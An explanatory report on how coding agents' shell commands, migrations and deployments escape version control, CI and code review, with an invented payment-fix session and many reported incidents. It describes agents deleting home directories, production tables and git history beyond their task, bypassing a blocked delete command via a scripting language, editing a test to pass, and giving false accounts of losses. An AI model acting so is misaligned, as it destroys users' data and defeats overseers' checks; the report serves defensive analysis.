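# Which coding agent actions escape version control, CI and code review

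## What do version control, CI and code review check?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files, runs commands and calls services in a loop to complete a software task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the Cursor editor. Software teams had ways of catching bad changes long before these tools appeared. Version control keeps a history of the code, continuous integration (CI) runs automated tests on each proposed change, and in code review a colleague reads the change before it joins the main copy. These checks all work on text. An agent produces text too, but it also runs commands, which can delete files, contact servers or alter a database without leaving anything for a tester or a colleague to look at.

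### The agent loop and its tools

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop step by step. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for one action, such as running a command and reporting its output. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no further tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls, so the final message may omit much of what happened on the machine.

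Harnesses offer two kinds of tool for working on files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files and compared six major harnesses, all of which had both kinds. Built-in tools read, write and search files. The harness implements these itself, so it can check each path and then refuse the call or ask the user. The shell tool accepts any command a person could type, such as one that runs a test suite, installs a package, calls git or starts a script. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Agents need the shell tool because the built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations, but the rules that guard the built-in tools do not apply to it.

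Agents also commonly search the web and connect to outside services such as issue trackers or databases. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. The harness's own protection does not always cover these connections. For example, Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes a command can reach. But Bolin noted that this sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, so tools from an MCP server have to enforce their own limits.

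A file edit spells out its changes in the call, but a shell command, according to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), can start code whose behavior the command's text does not show. Even after the command runs, the harness may not have a record of what it changed. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes the shell tool description that one harness supplies to its model. The description lists network calls, package installs and git operations among the possible side effects, and includes a note that the harness does not track which files a command touched. The model has to run `git status` to find out, and git's records cover less than one might expect.

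### One change, from edit to release

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. The agent edits one source file and adds a test. The change then reaches users through the pull-request path: commit, pull request, automated tests, review, merge and deployment.

A Git commit records what someone chose to include, not everything that happened on the machine. Git's handbook chapter *Recording Changes to the Repository* defines a file as tracked if it was in the last snapshot or if someone has since staged it with `git add`. Every other file in the folder is untracked. A commit stores the staged versions as a new snapshot. If the agent stages the date parser and then edits it again before committing, the commit holds the earlier version, and the later edit stays on disk as an unrecorded modification.

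The agent pushes the commit to a branch on GitHub and opens a pull request, which proposes merging that branch into the main one. This starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests proposed changes. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a workflow tied to pull requests runs by default when someone opens or reopens the request or adds commits to it. The workflow tests the merged result, so it can catch a fix that works on its own branch but breaks when combined with a change a colleague has just merged. If the two versions conflict, the workflow does not run until someone resolves the conflict. CI tests only the committed code, so the results would be the same even if the agent had also deleted a file from the developer's home folder.

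A reviewer then opens the "Files changed" tab, which shows what would change if the pull request merged, as GitHub's *Branches* explains. The tab compares the newest version of the proposed branch with the last commit that both branches share, so the reviewer sees only the changes made on the proposed branch. For the date fix, those are a few lines in two files. But GitHub may not show a change if the pull request exceeds GitHub's size limits or if a rule in the repository's `.gitattributes` file hides the changed file.

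A failed test or a reviewer's objection blocks a merge only if an administrator has turned on branch protection, a set of rules for important branches. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that required reviews let collaborators change the branch only through a pull request with enough approvals. Required status checks mean that each listed check must end as successful, skipped or neutral, so a skipped check doesn't block the merge. An approval still counts after later pushes unless the team has chosen to dismiss stale approvals. By default, a protection rule blocks deletion of the branch and force pushes, which can remove commits from its history, but it exempts administrators. An agent working under an administrator's login would also be exempt, which is easy to overlook when a developer starts one on a laptop where they have already signed in.

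The last check comes between merge and release. A team can define an environment such as "production" and attach conditions to it. According to GitHub's *Manage environments*, a job that deploys there cannot start or read the environment's secrets until it meets those conditions. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* lists conditions that include approval by one of up to six named people or teams, a delay of up to 30 days, and a limit on which branches may deploy. This is arguably the strongest of the checks, because it withholds secrets as well as permission. But it applies only to jobs that run through GitHub's own pipeline, so it does not stop an agent from running a deployment command on a laptop with a key stored there. Administrators can bypass the check by default, and on GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans required reviewers are available only for public repositories.

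### What git leaves out

Git does not record changes to files outside the repository, such as a shell configuration file or a document in the next folder. Inside the repository, it skips whatever the team has listed in `.gitignore`. The handbook recommends that list for logs and build products, but Zhong and colleagues observed that ignored files are often sensitive or large. For example, keeping a local password file out of git is good practice, but it also means that git cannot restore the file.

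Version control also does not protect uncommitted work. Git's *Undoing Things* says that Git can almost always recover anything that was committed, including commits on deleted branches, but that uncommitted work is probably gone for good once lost. A few git commands cause this loss. For example, `git checkout -- <file>` discards the uncommitted edits to a file. An agent may make many changes between commits, and may be working in a folder where the developer had unfinished edits.

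Some harnesses partly fill this gap. Claude Code copies a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version even if it was never committed to git. Anthropic describes these checkpoints as separate from git and limited to file changes. They cannot reverse an action on a database, a remote service or a deployment.

Git's *Plumbing and Porcelain* explains that git stores almost everything in one ordinary directory, `.git`, inside the project. Copying that directory makes a nearly complete backup, and deleting it destroys the local history. Git does not stop a program with the user's permissions from deleting it, and as Zhong and colleagues pointed out, an agent is such a program. A copy on a code host can protect the history because it holds whatever the developer has pushed. The harness can also protect it. According to a copy of the Codex documentation hosted by Mintlify,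 Codex keeps `.git` read-only even in the mode that lets the agent write to the rest of the workspace.

Git also records nothing when an agent reads a file, sends a network request or calls a cloud service, because none of these actions changes a tracked file.

### Proposed text and immediate effects

Every check on the pull-request path examines a proposed change to text before it takes effect for anyone else. This works well for the date fix. Reviewers can read the whole change, and users keep running the old parser until the fix merges and deploys. If the fix turns out to be wrong, someone can restore the old text by reverting the commit.

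A shell command takes effect when it runs, without waiting for review. If the same agent empties a table in a shared test database while looking into the date bug, the rows are gone before there is anything to commit. The pull request won't show the deletion, so a stricter reviewer wouldn't catch it.

Version control, CI and code review seem to cope with ordinary edits, even in large numbers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company where AI-authored pull requests grew to about 90% of the total and overall volume reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The share that merged stayed essentially flat. Pull requests that undo earlier ones rose 1.4-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. But merges and reverts are coarse measures of quality, and close human reading probably doesn't explain the result. The load per reviewer roughly doubled,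 and so did the typical reviewer's approvals without comments, while reviews with comments did not increase. Automated review also replaced some human review.

People have never reviewed every code change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. About 80% of those without detectable AI use had a formal review by a person other than the author, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code also fell by roughly half from their level in early 2024. So a good deal of source code merges after only automated tests, or with almost no checks. This is tolerable mainly because a bad edit stays in the history, where people can find it and revert it. But reverting restores only the text of the code. If the faulty version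 ran for a day and wrote wrong dates into customer records, those records stay wrong.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints agent instructions that draw a similar line. They let the agent freely take "local, reversible actions like editing files or running tests" but require confirmation for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others, such as dropping a database table, force-pushing or posting to an outside service. This is a sensible default, but a command's name does not show whether its effects will be local and reversible, because running tests and building a project both run code. Zhong and colleagues gave the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a Rust project. If a dependency is malicious, its build script can read the user's private login key and alter the shell configuration while the approval prompt shows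 only a normal build.

### What counts as an escape

In this report, an action escapes if its effect happens outside the pull-request path or before a check on that path acts. Deleting an ignored file, for example, happens outside the path. When CI runs proposed code before a person reviews it, the code is on the path, but the reviewer can't prevent what it does during that run.

The definition is based on effects because one command can have several. When an agent installs a package, the new entry in the project's dependency list is covered, because it goes into the commit and a reviewer can object to it. Any script that the package runs during installation has already finished by the time of the review, so its effects have escaped.

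Saying that an action escapes means only that the pull-request path will not prevent any harm the action does. It does not imply that anything went wrong. Looking up documentation on the web escapes review, and so does nearly every test run on a developer's machine.

A sandbox escape occurs when an agent reaches a file, network or process that its sandbox should have blocked. An action can escape version control and review without escaping the sandbox, as when an agent deletes an ignored file in a folder where the sandbox permits writing. Often there is no active sandbox. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, three of the six harnesses had sandboxing off by default and a fourth had none.

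The remaining check is the approval prompt, which asks a person to allow a tool call before it runs. Prompts come at the right moment, but how many a user gets depends on settings. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from confirming every action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to full autonomy, with practice moving toward the autonomous end. The paper argues that at that end, the agent's own judgment is the only check between an instruction and an irreversible effect.

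## How can you tell whether an action is covered?

It can be hard to tell whether a particular action escapes, and most escapes are harmless. The four tests below are meant to help identify escapes and pick out the ones that deserve attention. They are this report's synthesis, not an established standard.

### Four tests

1. Visibility: does the effect appear in the diff?
2. Timing: does a check act before the effect?
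3. Recovery: can someone undo the effect from the record?
4. Enforcement: does something the agent cannot change enforce the check?

An action that fails on visibility or timing escapes. Recovery and enforcement show how much that matters.

For visibility, the relevant diff is the one a reviewer sees in the pull request. A developer may see less in the terminal, because a plain `git diff` omits changes already staged and never shows the content of a new file, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Ignored files normally appear in neither diff. However, Debian's *gitignore* manual page notes that ignore rules do not affect files git already tracks, so if someone committed a password file before adding it to the ignore list, later edits to it will still show up.

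Even for ordinary code, the diff shows the result and not how the agent got there. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Fan, 2026) tested whether automated reviewers do better when they can also read the trajectory, which is the log of the agent's steps. The experiment used 339 implementations of 113 tasks and measured how many of a set of reference review comments the reviewers matched. Access to the full log raised the average share matched from 23.0% to 25.9%, but helped in only four of six configurations. Other ways of presenting and using the log gained 4 to 7 percentage points. Logs therefore seem to help modestly in reviewing code. They would probably help more with an action that the diff leaves out entirely, such as deleting a database table, but reviewers would read the log only after the table had been deleted.

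This is why timing needs its own test. Only checks on the pull-request path count toward it. An approval prompt or a tool's own refusal may still stop an action that escapes, but neither is part of version control, CI or review.

For recovery, the record is git's history. A database backup can do the same job for data if someone has set one up. Some effects can't be undone. The approval system in *Shall We Approve?* can roll back changes inside an isolated container, but not effects that reach outside it. The system also treats reading a protected credential file as a consequence in itself, even if the command prints and sends nothing. A team can replace an exposed key, which makes the old one useless but doesn't undo the exposure.

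Enforcement matters because agents can disable many guards themselves. A pre-commit hook is a script that can refuse a commit, for example because a test fails, but according to Git's documentation the `--no-verify` option bypasses it. BigBinary describes a stronger guard in the web framework Rails, which marks a production database and refuses to load a new schema (the definition of its tables) over it. Setting one environment variable disables that guard too.

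These switches are meant for people with a good reason to use them, but an agent trying to get a command to succeed can find them too. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) quotes error messages from database tools that name the flag for skipping the warning. Madden was promoting a new version of one such tool, Prisma, but the point holds for any guard whose error message includes the way to bypass it. Branch protection is harder to get around because it runs on GitHub's servers, as is a read-only database login, because the database rejects the write however the agent phrases the command. Neither helps if the agent also has an administrator's login.

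### Twelve actions in an invented session

In this invented example, a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a failing payment test and leaves it running on a laptop, with approval prompts off and no sandbox. The repository requires a review and passing tests before a merge, and the agent's login cannot override those rules. A file called `.env` holds the database password and the payment provider's key.

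The agent reads `.env` to see how the test connects, fetches a page of the provider's documentation and installs a newer version of the provider's package. It corrects a rounding error in the source code and changes the amount the test expects. It then runs the tests against whichever database is in the settings. To get a clean run, it deletes an ignored folder of saved receipts and discards the developer's unfinished edits to another file. The fix needs a new database column, so the agent writes and runs a migration, a script that changes the database's structure. It also edits the CI configuration to give the tests more time, and pushes the branch. Finally, it changes a file that describes the shop's cloud servers and applies the change to the live account.

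| Action | Visible in the diff? | Check before the effect? | Undo from git's history? | Check out of the agent's reach? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit source code | Yes | Yes | Yes, once committed | Yes | Full |
| Edit the test | Yes | Yes, mainly review | Yes, once committed | Review yes, the test itself no | Full |
| Read `.env` | No | No | No | No check | None |
| Install a package whose install script runs | Dependency entry only | Not for the script | Dependency entry only | Not for the script | Partial |
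| Run tests against the configured database | No | No | No | No check | None |
| Delete an ignored folder | No | No | No | No check | None |
| Discard uncommitted work | No | No | No | No check | None |
| Fetch a web page | No | No | No | No check | None |
| Push a branch | Commits only | Before merge, not before publication | Text only | For the merge only | Partial |
| Edit the CI configuration | Yes | Before merge, not before a CI run | Text only | For the merge only | Partial |
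| Run a database migration | Migration file only | Not for the database | Migration file only | Not for the database | Partial |
| Apply an infrastructure change | Configuration file only | Not for the live servers | Configuration file only | Not for the live servers | Partial |

Two of the twelve actions have full coverage, five have partial coverage and five have none. These proportions depend on which actions were chosen, and a session of mostly edits would have much better coverage.

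The source edit is fully covered as long as the agent only writes the code. If the agent also runs that code on the laptop, whatever the code does there is a separate action that escapes version control, CI and code review.

The test edit is less clearly covered. If the agent has changed the expected amount to match a wrong result, the edited test will pass in CI. The reviewer can still see the changed number and object to it, which is enough for coverage under these criteria. In a repository that merges on passing tests alone, it would be hard to justify marking this row as covered.

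In each of the partial cases, text goes to review after the action has already had some other effect. These are probably the easiest actions to misjudge, because the reviewer sees a sensible change and may assume it is still only a proposal. With the migration, for example, the reviewer can ask for a different column type, but the database the agent reached already has the new column. Reverting the commit removes the migration file but does not change the database. The infrastructure change works the same way, often with more at stake. Tom's Hardware reported a case in which an agent running commands for Terraform, a tool that makes cloud resources match configuration files, deleted a developer's live setup. The developer recovered the data within about a day with help from Amazon support.

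Pushing a branch starts the checks that come before a merge, but it also copies the commits to a server where other people can read them. If the agent has committed the payment key by mistake, a reviewer may spot it, but only after the push has exposed it to everyone with access to the repository. Pushing can also start a CI run. According to GitHub's documentation, each run uses the version of the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, although some events also require the file to exist on the default branch. The agent's edit to the CI configuration can therefore take effect when the agent pushes it, before anyone has reviewed it.

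Whether a package installation is covered depends on the package manager and its version. npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, used to run install scripts automatically. GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (July 2026) that npm version 12 no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless someone explicitly allows them. This is an improvement because it puts a check before the effect. It does less against an agent that is trying to make the installation work, because npm keeps the list of allowed packages in the project's `package.json`, which the agent can edit. That edit will appear in the diff, but the script may have run by then. The block also doesn't cover the package's ordinary code, which runs when the test suite loads it.

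The five actions with no coverage vary widely in how much harm they can do. Fetching a page of public documentation is usually harmless, and few teams would want a colleague to have to approve it. Losing the developer's unfinished edits could mean redoing a day's work. The test run could be harmless or could empty a database, and the command would look the same either way.

### Why the command text is a poor guide

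*Shall We Approve?* illustrates the problem with `make clean && make`, a common command for deleting old build files and compiling again. A project file called the Makefile determines what `make clean` deletes. In one of the paper's two example workspaces, it deletes only the `build` folder, but in the other it deletes the source code and git's history. Anyone who judges the command by its text alone has to give the same answer for both workspaces.

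The same problem limits rules that recognize dangerous commands by name. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* includes the tool description of a harness that rejects `rm -rf`, `sudo`, `git push` and `git reset --hard` by default, and runs a list of read-only commands, including `cat`, without prompting. Such rules are worth having because they stop the obvious cases. But `cat` can print a password file, and a rule that looks only for `rm -rf` in the command would miss the same deletion inside a Makefile.

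Running tests is perhaps the most important example, because agents do it constantly and it sounds safe, which in many projects it is. Django's *Writing and running tests* explains that this web framework creates separate, blank databases for tests, by default putting `test_` in front of the database's name, and destroys them at the end of the run. But Django has no separate test version of the cache, which holds temporary copies of data, so running the tests on a production system can put test data into the live cache.

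Other projects leave the choice of database to the settings. *ADR-D39* (Pérez Canales, 2026), a design record for a project called PROTEA, reports that the project's live database had been wiped four times. A code audit found two ways this could happen. The first was an ordinary test run. The test setup normally starts a throwaway database, but if four environment variables contain connection details, it uses the database they point to, and about fifteen test files then drop and recreate every table. The project's secrets file sets those four variables. A developer who loaded that file and then ran the usual `pytest` command with database tests switched on would therefore wipe the live database. The second was a web request that could reset the database without a login when authentication was off. *ADR-D39* does not say which path caused which wipe and does not mention a coding agent, so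 it is evidence only about the command.

The project now stops the test run if the target has the name of a known real database or is the developer's local server. This is reasonable protection against an accident, but one environment variable overrides it, so an agent that can set environment variables can turn it off.

This kind of problem doesn't seem unique to PROTEA. In the forum post *Tests keep getting run on my dev db rather than test db*, jaracas, a developer using a different framework (Laravel), reported that the usual test command sometimes ran against the development database and wiped several gigabytes of data.

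A command can also sound as if it only reads data when it can delete it. `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of a database's structure. It may use a disposable "shadow" database, which Madden says Prisma empties at the start of every run without asking. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report from July 2026 that a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 gave this command the address of the live database as the shadow database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables, although most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt. People make the same mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a user of the hosting service Railway describes typing the production address into the same option and losing every table, on a plan with no automatic backups. To catch this mistake, a person approving the command would have to recognize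 the address in it as production and know what Prisma does to a shadow database.

Drawing on a US government model for access control, Ji and colleagues list three things an agent needs to know to act safely: the action, the object it applies to and the environment in which it takes place. The command `pytest` specifies the action at most. The object and the environment come from a settings file, an environment variable or a login from earlier in the day. Ji and colleagues' benchmark therefore scores agents mainly by comparing the state of the environment before and after a run. Some newer approval systems similarly run a command in isolation and judge its observed effects.

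So in the payment session, the developer can't judge the row for running tests from the command alone. They have to find out which database the settings point to and what the agent's login is allowed to do there.

### The gap between task and authority

The developer in the invented session asked the agent to get one test to pass. The credentials on the laptop also let it alter the database and change live servers, and nothing restricted them to that task. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes this as a gap between an agent's mandate and its effective authority. The mandate is what the agent has been asked and allowed to do, judged from evidence such as the user's instructions, tickets, company policy and approved exceptions. Effective authority is what the agent can actually cause, given its tools, credentials, network access and any enforced limits.

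The distinction helps explain why written instructions often protect less than they seem to. Telling an agent to leave production alone narrows its mandate, but its effective authority stays the same until someone removes the credential or adds a working block. A permission system may not detect the difference either. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that an action can be within a system's permissions and still violate what the organization intended.

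The mandate is often unclear. In the payment session, the source edit is clearly within it, applying an infrastructure change probably isn't, and running the migration could be argued either way. Salomon and colleagues would label cases like the migration "unknown" and send them for review without automatically treating them as violations. This seems right, since people often give short instructions and expect the agent to work out the intermediate steps.

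The main example is an anonymized case from a paper dated August 2026. Three developers on one team ran coding agents with per-command approvals turned off because routine confirmations interrupted their work. Their development environments also contained credentials that could reach production databases. While helping with legitimate debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and its contents, on production systems. Each deleted only a scratch table that the developer had recently created for the debugging and planned to rebuild. A later review found that the actions were authorized and harmless and that no production data was lost. The organization did not treat them as security incidents.

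Both deletions escaped by the four tests. They appeared in no diff, and no check came before them. Recovery hardly mattered, because the tables were disposable. But the setup had no way to distinguish a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran. With a different table name, the same access could have led to something closer to the case Fortune (2025) reported, in which an agent made by Replit deleted a live company database.

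Salomon and colleagues say that the case is not a prevalence estimate, and it can't support one because it covers only three developers on one team. The underlying records are confidential, so nobody outside can check them. The researchers also work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, so they have an interest in the problem looking serious. Still, the account is fairly detailed. They reconstructed it from agent settings, session records, database logs and a review after the event. The case also involved no damage, and public incident reports would tend to miss cases like that.

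An alert about either command would probably have been closed, correctly, as harmless, but the access would have remained. So Salomon and colleagues propose that security teams track the standing combination of settings and credentials, and keep it open as a problem until someone narrows the access, adds a control or formally accepts the risk. For this team, they suggest read-only access to production by default, temporary extra access when a task needs it, and separate authorization before any change to the structure of a production database. They don't recommend a prompt for every command, arguing that people tire of prompts and click through them. They hypothesize that tracking exposures this way works better than handling alerts, but this is still untested.

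How much the gap matters also depends on what a person still approves. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define six levels of autonomy. At level 3, the agent runs commands while a person supervises and approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the person approves only the finished outcome, such as a pull request. The same product can work at either level, depending on how someone uses it. The payment session ran at level 4, or above it for the changes that went live without any approval. The pull request would show the developer the source edit, the test edit and the text from the five partly covered actions, but not that the receipts folder was gone or which database the tests had used.

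## What happens to files that git cannot restore?

In the payment session, the agent deleted an ignored folder of saved receipts and discarded the developer's unfinished edits. Git has no copy of either, so recovery depends on something else, such as a backup, a cloud service's retention period or the harness's logs. In a study of 290 public reports (SOSP 2026), Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of harmful cases with a known outcome ended in permanent loss of at least some data.

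### What the public reports describe

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of them, 205, are GitHub issues. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of security flaws. They cover 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code (97), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

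The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents (confirmed harm), 49 as exploits (someone demonstrated a way to attack) and 83 as weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated impact). To assign finer labels, they analyzed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An AI agent then labeled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions.

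The table gives the results for the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports where the answer was unknown, and one row adds up to slightly over 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote data 44%, deleted data 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Inside the project 58%, system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
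| How did the agent react? | Carried on unaware 68%, recognized the harm and apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

In an earlier draft, Zhong and colleagues counted 180 reports with a known recovery outcome. The easy recoveries include cases where one git command restored the file. In a more laborious one, Codex deleted a 2,200-line code file it had judged unnecessary, and the user restored it from offline backups. Partial losses include uncommitted work, and total losses include personal files with no backup.

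Git cannot always undo the harm an agent does inside a project. In one report, the coding agent Cline overwrote a whole `.env` file with a single variable, destroying every other credential in it. In another, Claude Code deleted 11 hours of output from an image-recognition job while the user slept. Teams often keep credential files and job output out of git.

These percentages describe published complaints, so they can't show how often agents lose files. The 40% figure is probably too high for agent mistakes in general, because few people file a bug report about a deletion they quickly reversed. Some users may also have blamed the wrong program. One developer who had publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping uncommitted changes later traced the problem to a tool of their own.

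How an agent reacts to a loss matters for recovery because some copies of the files last only for a limited time. If an agent doesn't detect the loss, its final message won't prompt anyone to look for the missing files. Its attempts at repair can also do more damage. In one report, Claude Code deleted all of a user's unstaged files, presented old versions as a recovery and then deleted everything again. It therefore seems sensible to stop the agent after a loss and try to recover the files by hand.

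### Why the guards miss these commands

Zhong and colleagues identified the model as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review in 105. A report can have several causes. The counts include the 83 weaknesses, some of which are complaints that a harness prompts the user too often and involve no lost files. The harness figure therefore doesn't measure the harness's share of the damage.

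The most common model failure, found in 130 reports, was an action that did not match what the user wanted. Sometimes the agent pursued the wrong goal, as when it deleted years of teaching materials that it should have archived. Sometimes it went beyond the task, as when Copilot deleted all the project code after a user asked it to delete the files it had created. In other cases the agent got the command wrong, for example by misplacing a quotation mark in a path.

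In 56 reports, the model did not follow an explicit instruction, though the instruction was often still in its prompt. In 28 of these reports, the instruction was missing because harnesses shorten long sessions to make room, and even a better model can't follow a rule that is no longer in its prompt. Another 21 reports involved prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions that someone has planted in material it reads.

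Harnesses have rules meant to catch such mistakes, but the rules on built-in tools do not apply to shell commands, because other programs carry those out. In 77 reports, an agent used the shell for an action that a rule on a built-in tool would have covered. One Cursor user lost more than 350 GB from a drive even though protections against deleting files and against touching files outside the project were both on.

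Harnesses also filter shell commands by their text, but in 52 reports a filter misclassified a command's effect. In one case, Codex's filter blocked the usual deletion command, and the agent used a scripting language to delete the files instead.

A sandbox directly limits what an agent can affect, but 41 reports describe sandboxes that didn't suit the work. Some blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors, so users turned them off. The study found a similar problem with fixed permission rules, which were a factor in 130 reports. Some rules were loose enough to allow the damage, and others were so strict that users disabled them.

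Approval prompts work only if a person reviews the command and can tell what it will do. In 80 reports, the user or a setting had approved actions automatically. In one of these, a user clicked "allow always" while an agent was installing packages, and Gemini then deleted the documents, downloads and desktop folders. In 31 reports, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the command. The paper shows Codex asking to run a dense multi-part script to replace one word in one file.

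Like the built-in rules, the undo features in some harnesses miss changes made by shell commands. In the earlier draft's comparison of six harnesses, Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot could roll back only changes made with their built-in tools, and Codex had no rollback. OpenCode and Gemini kept snapshots in a separate git repository. The draft attributes 65% of the damage to shell commands, so an undo feature that covers only built-in tools would miss most of it.

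### 48,000 files behind Windows links

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* based its report on that post, which is no longer online. Later coverage, such as SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, relied on TechRadar, so it adds little confirmation.

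The project was software for analyzing historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to fix copies of the files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last task was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy of the project used for testing.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. Instead of removing these links, the script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. It logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The agent told the developer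 that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

The script also damaged the project's `.git` folder. InternetUA reports that git's index, which lists the tracked files, survived, but the stored file contents and history did not. Git could still show thousands of file names but had no data to restore the files from. The developer admitted to having no up-to-date copy on a remote server. From such a copy, git could have restored every file in the pushed commits, but not ignored files or edits made since the last push.

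Ordinary checks would likely have missed this. An approval prompt would probably have shown a script for deleting the old mirror, a reasonable step in the task. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on Windows without WSL2, a Linux layer. Even a working sandbox would have allowed the deletions if it let the agent write to the live project.

Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, but the mechanism is believable because the SOSP study includes an earlier report of the same mistake. In that case, Claude Code followed junctions while removing extra working copies of a project and deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

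### Documents that were empty on disk

Cloud storage services can save disk space by keeping a file's contents online and leaving only a placeholder on the computer. The placeholder appears in the folder as the file normally would.

In one report in the study, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer tasks, copied documents from an iCloud folder where the local versions were zero-byte placeholders, so the copies were empty too. It then deleted the originals, and the user lost 110 sensitive legal documents. Copying before deleting is normally the careful way to move files, but checking that every file name had arrived would not have revealed the problem. Someone would have had to compare file sizes or open a document.

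Git could have restored these documents only if someone had already committed their full contents, and few people keep legal papers in git. Committing the agent's copies just before the deletion would have preserved only empty files.

An ordinary backup can fail for the same reason. According to a support note reproduced by BugZero, the backup program Veeam Agent silently skips OneDrive files that exist only online, because their contents are not on the disk. The user may not notice that these files are missing from the backup until they need one.

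The remaining option is to recover the files from the cloud service. In the Cursor forum thread *Critical Data Mismanagement and Accidental 100GB Migration by AI Agent*, a user feared that an agent had lost their business files in OneDrive. A reply said that the contents were almost certainly still online if the agent had moved the files rather than deleted them. Deleted files may be recoverable only for a limited time. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, using terminal commands that bypass the Mac's Trash. Davidov recovered the photos because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

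### Deleted home directories

Docker also reconstructs a case from December 2025, in which a developer asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. The agent wrote one deletion command that named three project folders and then `~/`, the shell's shorthand for the user's home directory. The command deleted everything it could reach there, including the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. It also deleted the store of saved passwords, so Claude Code could no longer log in. The drive had already cleared the freed space by the time the developer tried to recover the files.

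Git could have restored only code that the developer had pushed to a server. Any repository kept in the home directory would have lost its `.git` folder along with its files, and the personal documents were never in git. Docker uses the case to promote the sandbox it sells for coding agents, but the SOSP study also lists the incident.

In November 2025 a user reported a similar loss after Claude Code created a folder named `~` by mistake and then tried to delete it. The shell expanded the name to the home directory. In a case reported in October 2025, a deletion started from the root of the file system and removed every file the user owned. Docker says that approval prompts were on and that the permission system failed to detect the danger. That explanation is hard to check because, according to Zhong and colleagues, the logs did not capture the exact command.

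The problem has continued with newer models. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that an agent had mistaken the home directory for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, published by Tom's Hardware the same month, described a loss during a test of safeguards against deletion.

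Other companies' agents have done this too. In a March 2026 OpenAI forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user said they asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, but it deleted about 700 GB from across the C: drive. According to the SOSP study's entry for the thread, at least eight more users had similar complaints.

In most of these cases, the user asked for some kind of cleanup and the agent deleted things in the wrong place. This is a wrong-target failure, in which an agent acts on the wrong path, database, account or environment. Telling an agent to be careful about deleting files may not help much, because the agent has misidentified which files it should delete.

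### Damage to git itself

Agents use git constantly, and some of its everyday commands discard work. In one case from the study, Gemini wiped 11.5 hours of uncommitted work, and in another, Claude Code wiped two days' worth. Codex discarded a user's unrelated edits to produce a "clean" pull request, which would have made the change look tidier to a reviewer. Similar reports continued after the study ended. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (yurukusa, 2026) documents three between April 25 and May 8.

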